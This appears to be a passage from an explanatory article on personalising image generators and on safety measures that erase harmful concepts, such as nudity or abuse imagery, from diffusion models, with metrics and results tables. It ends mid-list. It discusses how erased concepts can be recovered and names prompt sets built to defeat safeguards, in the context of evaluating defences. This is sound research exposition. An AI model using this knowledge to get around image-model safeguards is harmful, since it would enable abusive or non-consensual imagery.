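All these methods need a training run for every new subject. Image adapters need only one, in which developers train the adapter on a large collection of pictures. After that, it accepts any reference picture without further training. *IP-Adapter* (2023) passes the reference through an image encoder and adds a second set of cross-attention layers for the resulting vectors:

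Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V + μ·softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d)·V′

The keys K and values V come from the prompt, while K′ and V′ come from the reference picture. The weight μ sets how strongly the reference counts. If the prompt contributes 0.2 to one coordinate and the reference contributes 0.6, the result is 0.5 with μ = 0.5 and 0.8 with μ = 1. With μ = 0, the model works from text alone, as *Exploring Textual Semantics Diversity for Image Transmission in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) notes. The adapter has about 22 million parameters and also works with other models fine-tuned from the same base.

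Its quality depends on the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues point out that encoders such as CLIP capture a picture's overall features, including irrelevant ones. If the user's photo shows a dog on a sofa, the sofa may also appear in a generated image of the dog on a beach.

More recent generators take reference pictures directly as input. *DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models such as Flux-Kontext and OmniGen2 as processing visual and text tokens together in one transformer, the type of network also used in language models. Each part of the new picture can then draw on a specific part of the reference, such as the white paw, rather than only on a summary of the whole.

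The table compares what each method needs. The training times for Textual Inversion and DreamBooth come from Zhang and colleagues and vary with the hardware.

| Method | Example pictures | Training for a new subject | Stored for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 3–5 | More than 20 minutes | A few kilobytes |
| DreamBooth | 3–5 | 5–10 minutes | A copy of the trained weights, often gigabytes |
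| DreamBooth with LoRA | 3–5 | Minutes | The thin matrices, 1.6% of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 8 |
| IP-Adapter | 1 | None | The reference picture |
| Flux-Kontext | 1 | None | The reference picture |

Wang and colleagues report that Flux-Kontext takes 34 seconds to generate a picture on an A100. That is much less work than fine-tuning for someone who wants a single picture of their dog. Fine-tuning can still make sense for a subject that appears in hundreds of pictures, or one that a single photograph doesn't show clearly.

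### Measuring resemblance

Ruiz and colleagues introduced a test with 30 subjects and 25 prompts for each. They measured subject fidelity as the cosine similarity between feature vectors of generated pictures and of real photographs of the subject. This score is called CLIP-I when the vectors come from CLIP, and DINO when they come from the DINO network. They prefer DINO because CLIP was trained with captions and can give two different yellow clocks nearly the same vector. They measured prompt fidelity with CLIP-T, which works like CLIPScore.

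Both methods in this comparison used Stable Diffusion. The last two rows give the share of comparisons in which people preferred each method, and they were undecided in the rest.

| Measure | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.569 | 0.668 |
| CLIP-T | 0.255 | 0.305 |
| People's choice, resemblance to the subject | 22% | 68% |
| People's choice, match with the prompt | 12% | 81% |

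DreamBooth was better on both subject fidelity and prompt fidelity, so a better method can improve the two together. Within a single method, though, they usually conflict, because a photograph shows the subject in one pose, light and place. If all the examples show the dog lying on a sofa, the training loss falls when the model reproduces the sofa as well as the dog. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the learned word can then dominate cross-attention, so the rest of the prompt has little effect. A model trained too long on a cat may ignore a request for sunglasses. With too little training, it may add the sunglasses but draw a different cat.

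Gal and colleagues found the same conflict in Textual Inversion and could shift the balance by changing the learning rate. The further the new vector moved from those of ordinary words, the more the images resembled the subject, but the less they followed prompts that put it in new scenes. Splitting the description over two or three new words brought no clear gain in resemblance and made the subject harder to edit.

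Copying an example picture inflates the subject score. In Ruiz and colleagues' test, different real photographs of the same subject had an average DINO similarity of 0.774. A system that returned one of four examples unchanged would match that one perfectly and the other three about as well as any real photograph. It would score (1 + 3 × 0.774)/4 = 0.83, higher than the 0.774 expected for a new real photograph of the subject.

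Less extreme copying also raises the DINO score. When Ruiz and colleagues removed the class-preservation term, the score rose from 0.684 to 0.712, while a measure of variety among the pictures fell from 0.391 to 0.371. Part of the apparent gain in resemblance probably came from repeating the examples' poses and backgrounds.

### Rewarding new poses

In *DivRL*, Wang and colleagues try to make Flux-Kontext's pictures more varied without losing the subject. One of their two measures, Visual Semantic Matching (VSM), finds corresponding parts in the reference and the new picture, such as the left ear in each, and gives the share that look closely alike. Because it compares these parts wherever they appear, it is less sensitive to changes of pose than an ordinary similarity score.

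The second measure, nSSM, captures changes of pose and viewpoint. The program divides each picture into a grid and compares every cell with every other cell of the same picture, which gives a map of how the parts are arranged. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two maps:

nSSM = 1 − ρ

A dog in the same pose as in the reference has a ρ near 1, so its nSSM is near 0.

Wang and colleagues trained the model with Flow-GRPO in two stages of 3,200 steps each. The first stage rewards nSSM alone. This encourages new poses, but a picture of some other dog can also score highly, and such pictures began to appear. The second stage therefore subtracts a penalty when VSM falls below 0.5:

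R = nSSM − 5·(0.5 − VSM)² if VSM < 0.5, and R = nSSM otherwise

For example, a near-copy with nSSM 0.10 and VSM 0.95 gets a reward of 0.10, and a wrong dog with 0.80 and 0.20 gets 0.80 − 5 × 0.09 = 0.35. The right dog in a new pose, with 0.60 on both measures, gets the highest reward, 0.60. Once the resemblance passes the threshold, closer copying does not raise the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding a weighted sum of the two measures, but no weighting improved both.

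They tested the result on 150 subjects with nine prompts each. Higher is better in every column. The variety score is nSSM, calculated with DINO's features.

| Model | CLIP-T | DINO | VSM | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux with IP-Adapter | 0.274 | 0.568 | 0.481 | 0.531 |
| OmniGen | 0.293 | 0.474 | 0.464 | 0.546 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.301 | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.496 |
| Flux-Kontext | 0.283 | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.433 |
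| Flux-Kontext, trained on VSM only | 0.278 | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.383 |
| Flux-Kontext, trained on nSSM only | 0.287 | 0.520 | 0.562 | 0.489 |
| Flux-Kontext, trained with DivRL | 0.279 | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.453 |

Training on VSM alone gave the highest subject scores and the least variety. The model kept the reference's poses and viewpoints, and sometimes its style even when the prompt asked for a different one. So although VSM tolerates changes of pose, a model can still raise its score by copying the reference. DINO scores have a different problem, because they can rise when the overall impression improves but the fine details do not. OmniGen2, for example, has a much higher DINO score than OmniGen but no better VSM.

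DivRL's own gains are modest. Variety rose by 0.020 and the DINO score by 0.006, while CLIP-T fell by 0.004. The gain in variety looks fairly reliable, because it also appeared with the three other VSM thresholds Wang and colleagues tried. The DINO gain in resemblance may be due to chance, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 should protect the subject better, yet it lowered the score from 0.600 to 0.560.

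These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DreamBooth and Textual Inversion because the two tests used different subjects and different versions of DINO. The comparison also leaves out the leading commercial image models.

### Adapting to a user's taste

A user may also want the model to learn their taste, whatever the subject. One person may prefer muted colours and empty space, while another prefers bright, crowded scenes. A reward model trained on many people's choices averages these tastes.

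A scorer that rates pictures the same way for everyone can predict one person's choices only up to a point. Average agreement in the HPDv2 preference data is 59.9%. If that is the chance that two people choose the same picture, even a perfect shared scorer would match one person's choices at most 72% of the time. It would reach 72% if every pair of pictures divided people 72 to 28, since 0.72² + 0.28² is about 0.60. Scorers can do better than this at predicting the pooled verdict of several people, but an individual user wants pictures that suit their own preferences.

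A simple taste profile adds a personal term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ( r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c) + u·[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] )

Here r is the shared score, f measures some feature of the picture, such as how muted its colours are, and u is the user's liking for that feature. The program shows the user a few pairs of pictures and finds the value of u that best fits their choices. It needs a penalty on large values of u, such as u²/2, because otherwise a single choice would push u towards infinity.

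Suppose the shared score rates both pictures in each pair equally and the muted one is higher by 1 on the feature. After the user chooses the muted picture once, the best u is 0.40, and the predicted chance that they will choose the muted picture in the next such pair is 60%. After four such choices, u is 1.04 and the chance is 74%, compared with 50% from the shared score alone. The system can then use the personal score to rank several pictures, or turn the profile into words and add them to the prompt.

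Real profiles have many features, and four choices leave many of them undetermined. If all the muted pictures were also landscapes, the program can't determine which quality the user liked. People also choose inconsistently, and no profile can predict those inconsistencies. The gain for a real user will therefore usually be smaller than in this example.

Textual Inversion is another option, since Gal and colleagues also used it to learn a style from a few pictures. A user could supply their favourites and ask for "a painting in the style of S*". But the new word S* captures whatever the pictures have in common, whether or not that is why the user likes them. If the favourites all come from one illustrator, the result imitates that illustrator.

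### Consent

Personalising a model with another person's face or work is more open to objection than personalising it with photographs of your own dog. *Generative Watermarking Against Unauthorized Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Reddit user published a DreamBooth model trained on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert, which let anyone make pictures in her style without her permission. The paper also cites a fabricated picture on Twitter that showed Elon Musk dating Mary Barra, the head of General Motors.

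Someone who puts a photograph of themselves online lets people look at it but hasn't agreed to appear in new scenes. This lack of consent matters more as personalisation needs fewer examples, because almost anyone with a social media account has published three photographs of themselves. Gal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method did not preserve identity well enough to cause concern about forged pictures of private individuals, but that reassurance is out of date because later methods reproduce faces much better. Sexualised pictures of real people are the gravest misuse, but even a harmless-looking forgery can damage someone's reputation.

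Artistic style is more contested. Artists have always learned by imitating one another, and copyright generally protects particular works rather than a way of drawing. But a fine-tuned model can produce thousands of pictures a day in an artist's style, and users can get them without paying the artist. A human imitator needs years of practice and produces far fewer. Gal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that artists could license their styles, which would work only if artists had some way to refuse people without a licence.

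### Protective perturbations

Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth aim to give artists and other people that ability. Before publishing a picture, its owner runs a program that makes small changes to the pixels. The picture should look nearly the same to people, but a model trained on it should learn the wrong thing.

Anti-DreamBooth protects photographs of faces. It alternates between training a stand-in DreamBooth model and adjusting the photographs' pixels, within a fixed limit, to increase that model's error. Alternating keeps the changes effective as the stand-in adapts to them. Glaze protects artistic style and doesn't need access to a diffusion model. It uses a style-transfer model to isolate the features that carry an artist's style, and alters the image mainly to change how a general image-recognition network represents those features.

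Anti-DreamBooth's designers tested it under several assumptions about what the owner knows, which *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises. In the most favourable case, the owner knows which generator and training caption the imitator will use. In harder cases, the owner doesn't know the caption, or the imitator uses a different generator. Chen and colleagues call the performance of such protections impressive under controlled conditions, although the changes often leave visible stripes or patterns. But none of the four protections they evaluated under more realistic conditions, including Anti-DreamBooth, remained effective.

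Researchers draw different conclusions about the approach as a whole. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective changes to pictures, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that it has a lasting basis because neural networks rely on faint patterns that people don't notice, and a decade of new designs has not removed this weakness. Changes calculated for one network also often affect others. But they also find that most protections have been tested only against opponents who make little or no effort to get around them, and that evidence from outside controlled tests is scarce. The owner also has to choose a protection by the time the picture is published, and an imitator can then use any tool that appears later.

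A lasting weakness in neural networks therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular picture will stay protected. An artist who publishes more work because they trust the protection may be more exposed than one who never used it.

Ma and colleagues point out that even a perfect protection of this kind would block all personalisation, including by a design service the artist has hired.

### Opt-outs and traceable marks

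An opt-out relies on rules instead of altered pixels. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training content and to respect machine-readable copyright reservations. An artist can therefore use a notice on a website to ask developers not to train on the pictures there.

This helps against a company that collects billions of pictures, but much less against personalisation. The person who fine-tuned a model on Mengert's work supplied the pictures, so it made little difference whether the original model had been trained on any of them. If a model accepts reference pictures, an imitator doesn't need to fine-tune it.

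A third approach, traceable marks, tries to provide evidence of imitation after it happens. Ma and colleagues built GenWatermark, which adds a faint signal to an owner's pictures before the owner shares them. Existing watermarks did little better than chance after personalisation, which changes almost everything in a picture except the subject. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the signal and its detector together, then trained the detector further on pictures that personalised models had generated from the marked examples.

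They tested the system on faces and artistic styles, with both Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the owner knows or marks | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Owner knows the imitator's model and prompts | Above 98% |
| Owner knows neither | About 74% |
| Half of the training pictures carry the mark | About 90% |
| A quarter of the training pictures carry the mark | 80% |

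The mark had little effect on picture quality. A standard measure of the difference between generated and original pictures changed by less than 1%, so authorised services could still use the marked examples.

An accuracy of 74% is too low to support an accusation based on one picture. Suppose an artist checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, 100 of which come from a model trained on marked work, and the detector is wrong on 26% of both groups. It will flag 74 of the 100, but also 234 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of the flagged pictures come from such a model. The evidence is stronger if someone has published many pictures from the same model, provided the detector's errors on them are largely independent. A mark also can't help with work that an artist published before adding it, which may be most of an established illustrator's work.

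## Removing harmful concepts from the model

People who appear in pictures can only protect the copies of those pictures that they control, but a developer can try to stop a generator from drawing certain things for any user. The developer can remove pictures from the training data, edit the finished model's weights, or steer each picture away from harmful content as the model generates it. Filters on prompts and finished pictures work outside the model and don't change what it can draw.

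### Filtering the training data

A generator has trouble drawing things that never appeared in its training data, so deleting harmful pictures before training is an obvious precaution. Deleting only those pictures isn't enough, because generators can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on separate pictures of dogs and surfboards can draw a dog on a surfboard. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may produce abuse imagery without having seen any. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations.

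To do this, developers need to find the pictures that show children. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic detectors, and the best one combined a vision-language model with a search of captions for 556 words. It found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child and wrongly flagged 35.0% of those that didn't. In their test set of pictures of people, about 169 in every 1,000 show a child. The detector would find 159 of these, miss 10, and discard 291 harmless pictures. The word list causes some of the false alarms because it matches parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". A detector that used only the picture found slightly fewer of the pictures that showed a child (87.9%) but wrongly flagged far fewer of the others (10.9%).

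Even a low miss rate leaves many pictures undetected in a large dataset. In LAION-Face, a collection of 34.3 million pictures with human faces, the same detector found 87.3% of the children but missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of them. A different detector found 92.4%, but labelling the whole collection with it would have cost about $23,400 and taken 11,920 days, processing one picture at a time.

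In released models, the effect of filtering the training data has depended heavily on what the developer removed. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the pictures an automatic scorer rated most likely to be explicit, but researchers later showed that it could still produce sexual content. An earlier team removed every picture of a person and could not get the resulting model to draw people at all, so it also could not make most of what users want.

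Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in for abuse imagery. The filtered models still produced it, but less reliably. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to models with downloadable weights, which users can train further. Real abuse imagery may be easier or harder to suppress than the stand-in, so the experiment can't measure exactly how much protection filtering gives.

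Filtering LAION-Face also made the model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the dataset's playground pictures had contained children. This didn't happen with CC3M, where more than half the pictures contain no people. A general measure of picture quality showed almost no significant change on either dataset.

### Erasure by fine-tuning

Filtering requires a new training run from scratch. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces a named concept. One of the earliest methods, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023), reverses the guidance formula and trains the result into the model. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes a procedure that needs only a text description of the concept, with no collection of harmful pictures:

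1. The program makes two copies of the model and freezes one.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in a partly denoised latent twice, once with the harmful prompt (e_c) and once with an empty prompt (e_u).
3. The program calculates the target e_u − η(e_c − e_u), where η sets the strength of the erasure.
4. It trains the other copy to output this target when it receives the harmful prompt.

The loss is the average squared distance from the target:

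L = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − (e_u − η(e_c − e_u))‖² ]

*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) sets η = 1. If the prediction is e_u = 0.2 for the empty prompt and e_c = 0.5 for the harmful word, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The harmful word used to raise the prediction by 0.3 and now lowers it by 0.3. Ordinary guidance then amplifies this reversal. At a guidance weight of 7.5, the original model gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, while the edited model gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05 if its prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.2.

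ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. It is suited to erasing concepts that people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers, and its designers recommend it for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The target moves the model away from the harmful concept without specifying what it should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that this kind of target also explains why several methods did not fully remove nudity.

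Other methods specify a replacement for the unwanted concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that maps the concept to a broader category, so that a request for a particular artist's style gives an ordinary painting. According to *All but One*, that method also affects nearby concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept affected others and found that a single fixed replacement was a poor choice. Their method picks a different replacement for each concept, and they report less damage to unrelated concepts.

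*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD for flow-matching models. It applies the loss to the predicted velocity instead of the noise, and also penalises attention to the harmful word.

### Editing the weights in one calculation

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) replaces the training run with a single calculation. It changes only the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values for cross-attention. For each original matrix W₀, it finds the matrix W that minimises

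a·Σ‖W·c_i − W₀·c_i*‖² + b·Σ‖W·c_j − W₀·c_j‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

In the first term, c_i is the vector for a harmful concept and c_i* the vector for its replacement, so the harmful word is pushed to give the output that the replacement gave before. The second term protects other concepts c_j by keeping their outputs where they were. The third discourages large changes in general. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs UCE with a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

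W = W₀·(a·Σc_i*c_iᵀ + b·Σc_jc_jᵀ + λI)·(a·Σc_ic_iᵀ + b·Σc_jc_jᵀ + λI)⁻¹

For example, suppose W₀ has one output and the weights (1, 0.5). The harmful concept has the vector (1, 0) and a harmless neighbour has (0.6, 0.8). Both give an output of 1, and the replacement gives 0. Without the protective term, the harmful concept's output falls to 0.33 and the neighbour's to 0.60. With it, the harmful concept's output is 0.40 and the neighbour's is 0.84. Because the two vectors overlap, the calculation has to trade removing the harmful concept against preserving the neighbour. The protective term also covers only the concepts that somebody listed.

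RECE, a later method, repeats a similar edit several times, each time targeting whatever still evokes the concept in the edited model. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* addresses removal requests that arrive one after another, where each new edit can disturb earlier ones.

### Training on safe and unsafe pairs

Developers can also use preference training for safety. Each training pair contains a safe and an unsafe picture for the same prompt, and Diffusion-DPO treats the safe one as preferred. The examples define the harm, so the developer doesn't have to describe it in a word or phrase.

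Preference training makes unsafe pictures less likely but doesn't rule them out. At its optimum, it multiplies the original odds of a safe picture by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between safe and unsafe pictures and β is the strength of the tie to the original model. If half the pictures for a prompt were originally unsafe and the gap is 4β, the unsafe share falls to 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. That may be good enough for mild nudity but not for abuse imagery. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) say that general preference methods often fail to suppress a concept fully, and cite DUO, a variant with data and penalties designed for removal, as an improvement.

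### Steering away during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and adds a second direction to the guidance formula. At each step, the network makes a third prediction, e_s, for a list of unsafe concepts. In simplified form, the program then combines the three predictions as

e = e_u + w[(e_c − e_u) − m(e_s − e_u)]

With the earlier numbers, e_s = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.7 instead of 2.45. SLD varies m across the latent and sets it to zero where the prompt doesn't steer the image towards the unsafe concepts, so harmless pictures should change less.

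SAFREE edits the encoded prompt and also filters the latent during generation. In the prompt, it finds the words closest to a set of unsafe concepts and removes the part of their vectors that points in the unsafe direction. If that direction is (1, 0), a word with the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes roughly (0, 0.8).

A developer can adjust or extend both methods without retraining, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also notes that such methods add computation for every picture. SLD's third prediction increases the computation at each step by about half.

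### Testing for harmful output

I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, is a common test of these methods. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared published methods on these prompts, using NudeNet software to count exposed body parts in the images. The table also includes AdvUnlearn and DES, which retrain the text encoder to represent unsafe prompts more like harmless ones. The third column leaves out bellies and armpits because they make up nearly half of the detections in the unedited model's images.

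| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Exposed body parts | Without bellies and armpits | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 851 | 445 | 26.46 |
| SLD, strong setting | 511 | 255 | 24.61 |
| SAFREE | 263 | 140 | 25.82 |
| UCE | 216 | 100 | 26.16 |
| ESD | 105 | 45 | 25.30 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27 | 9 | 23.82 |
| DES | 16 | 8 | 25.42 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns of counts. The two that leave the weights unchanged did worst, and the two that retrain the text encoder did best. UCE removed about three quarters of the detections with hardly any loss in CLIPScore.

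Violence, hate, self-harm and similar content are harder to define than nudity. On I2P prompts in those categories, a different classifier flagged 30.1% of the unedited model's pictures as unsafe, compared with 14.5% after UCE, 5.1% after AdvUnlearn and 2.2% after DES. For violent prompts, it still flagged 24.3% of the pictures after UCE. Such classifiers make mistakes, so small differences between the best methods mean little.

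### Damage to other concepts

UCE has a protective term because erasing one concept tends to damage others. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used image classifiers to check what the edited models could still draw. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the requested concept. For the unedited model, this was about 78% on the target concepts.

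| Method | Erased concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to get better at denoising these pictures, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO alternates between finding remaining traces of the concept and fine-tuning the model to remove them. All seven methods look successful in the first column, but the last three damaged unrelated concepts much more than the other four did.

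*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) warns that ESD-u can seriously degrade other concepts, so it prefers ESD-x. In Lu and colleagues' test, the two differ by less than one point. The measured damage may depend on which concepts a test counts as "other", since an average over unrelated objects can hide a large loss among closely related concepts. Removing "nudity", for instance, might spoil images of swimwear or classical sculpture but not of bicycles. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring which concepts are related to the erased one.

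### The hidden cost of safety

In their July 2026 paper, Yousaf and colleagues argue that the field has underestimated this damage. They reviewed papers on 12 safety methods and found that nearly all measured usefulness with CLIPScore and FID, usually using captions from the COCO photographs. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. It ignores the prompt, so a realistic picture of the wrong thing doesn't worsen the score.

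Yousaf and colleagues tested whether each method's pictures matched the details of their prompts. They generated one picture for each of TIFA's 4,081 prompts and had a vision-language model, Qwen-3-32B, answer 25,829 questions about objects, colours, counts and other details. They also used four parts of GenEval, and calculated CLIPScore and FID on 10,000 pictures. For safety, they used the sexual prompts from I2P and four sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The "unsafe" column gives the average percentage of prompts that led to a picture flagged for nudity. The last row shows their own method, SAGE.

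| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe | CLIPScore | FID | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.6 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD, medium setting | 59.8 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| RECE | 18.1 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 7.4 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| DES | 1.0 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
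| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES is the clearest example of the illusion in the paper's title. Its FID is better than the unedited model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower, a relative drop of 6.2%. Its score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. AdvUnlearn had the lowest unsafe rate, but its counting score fell from 63.6 to 44.5. Its protection against nudity therefore comes with worse results for unrelated prompts, such as a request for three apples.

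The results cast more doubt on FID than on CLIPScore. CLIPScore ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. So it detects the damage overall, but the differences look small, and it doesn't show which categories are damaged. For DES, it stayed at about the same level in every TIFA category, including food.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to what they call semantic collapse in the text encoder. Safety training pulls the vectors for different prompts closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours. They measure the first effect by the spread, the average squared distance of B prompt vectors from their mean:

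S = (1/B)·Σ‖z_i − z̄‖²

All the vectors have length 1. Two vectors at right angles have a spread of 0.5, and if training narrows the angle to 60 degrees, the spread halves to 0.25. The second effect is measured by comparing each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the two sets share three of seven distinct prompts, an overlap of 0.43.

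DES kept 80% of the original spread and AdvUnlearn about 72%. Within DES, the TIFA categories that lost more spread also tended to lose more accuracy. The drop in score had a correlation of −0.86 with the remaining spread and −0.90 with neighbour overlap, though these figures come from only 11 categories. The explanation also can't cover every method in the table, because MACE and STEREO edit the denoising network, not the text encoder, yet they lost 18.0% and 8.4% of their TIFA scores.

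SAGE adds two penalties to DES's training. One is max(0, S₀ − S), which applies only when the spread, S, falls below its original value, S₀. The other discourages changes to the pattern of each prompt's similarities to its 15 nearest neighbours. Preserving that pattern can also restore unsafe associations, so SAGE calculates the new similarities after shifting the vectors in the direction of "nudity". Without the shift, the unsafe rate in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%.

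This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations are, because protecting the encoder's structure recovered most of the lost accuracy. The spread matters less than the paper's emphasis suggests. TIFA was 76.0 with the neighbour penalty alone and 75.4 with both penalties, although the unsafe rate was slightly higher with the neighbour penalty alone, at 1.7%.

The safety figure for SAGE may be slightly too favourable, because Yousaf and colleagues chose 15 neighbours using prompts from the same sets that they used for evaluation. In those trials, the unsafe rate was about three times as high with 5 or 20 neighbours. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lost about as much on TIFA as AlignGuard, a method based on preference training (3.4 and 3.2 points), but SAGE left 12.2% of prompts unsafe and AlignGuard 36.5%. The models in these tests are several years old, and newer generators with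 different text encoders may lose more or less.

### Removal or a blocked route

A model that draws a meadow when asked for a gun may have lost the ability to draw guns, or only the connection between the word and the object. The picture alone doesn't show which, because generators also draw something coherent when the prompt is a random string of letters.

An edit that stops a model from drawing a concept can work in two ways, which Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt but leaves the ability to draw the concept in the weights. In removal, the prompt may still point to the concept, but the model can no longer produce it and generates something similar instead. Researchers have repeatedly recovered concepts from models that had supposedly lost them, which is strong evidence for avoidance in those cases.

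Lu and colleagues place UCE and both versions of ESD closer to avoidance, and gradient ascent and STEREO closer to removal. They also looked at what the models drew instead of the erased concept. After gradient ascent or task-vector editing, a model often produced one consistent substitute, as they would expect from removal, while the ESD models produced more varied pictures. They acknowledge that this evidence can mislead. Some methods looked thorough in one test and much less so in another, so the two categories are better seen as ends of a scale.

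Avoidance may be enough in an online product, as long as users can't reach the concept with any prompt. It gives much weaker assurance when the developer publishes the weights. But the methods closest to removal also did the most damage to unrelated concepts in Lu and colleagues' test, so a developer can't simply choose the most thorough one.

Researchers claim that recent methods improve both sides of this trade-off. Kusumba and colleagues say earlier methods failed partly because they treated every denoising step alike, when the early steps are far more uncertain than the late ones. Their method, EraseFlow, trains on whole paths from noise to picture. It generates paths with a safe prompt, such as "fully dressed person", and trains the model to follow them when given the harmful prompt. They prove that if the loss reached zero, both prompts would give the same distribution of pictures,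 but the proof covers only the harmful prompt used in training. They report that combining EraseFlow with existing methods such as AdvUnlearn and SAFREE cut failures on sexual content to 1%, from a previous best of 16%.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims provable erasure. Its method, SCORE, trains the generator against a classifier that predicts from a picture whether the prompt contained the concept. If the best possible classifier can only guess, the picture carries no information about the concept. Fu and colleagues concede that this rarely happens in practice, and one of their bounds doesn't support the claim. For a classifier with error rate e, the bound limits the remaining information to log(1/(1 − 2e)). At an error rate of 45%, the limit is 2.3, although information about a yes-or-no fact can't exceed log 2, or 0.69.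 As the classifier approaches pure guessing, the limit grows towards infinity, but it should fall to zero.

TEA, published in August 2026, applies similar adversarial training to the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a safe version that keeps the rest of the scene. A classifier learns to tell the two encodings apart, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable while keeping the safe prompts close to their original encodings. Training takes seconds, and generation is no slower afterwards. The researchers report that TEA was the most robust of the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had the lowest rate of successful attacks on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

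Their theory gives a limit on the harm that remains:

R_harmful ≤ R_safe + d/2

Here R is the probability that a prompt of a given kind produces the concept, and d measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, how well the best classifier in a chosen family can separate the encodings. If safe prompts produce the concept 1% of the time and d is 0.1, harmful prompts produce it at most 6% of the time. This limit applies to the average over a particular distribution of harmful prompts, so a single unusual prompt can produce the concept much more often. A classifier trained for a few seconds may also give a poor estimate of d.

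## Filters, legal duties and disputes over what counts as harm

A model can still produce some harmful pictures after training and editing, so companies that run one as a service add further checks outside the model. These checks also let a company change what it refuses without retraining the model.

### Checks around a deployed model

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes this sequence:

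1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it seems to break the company's policy.
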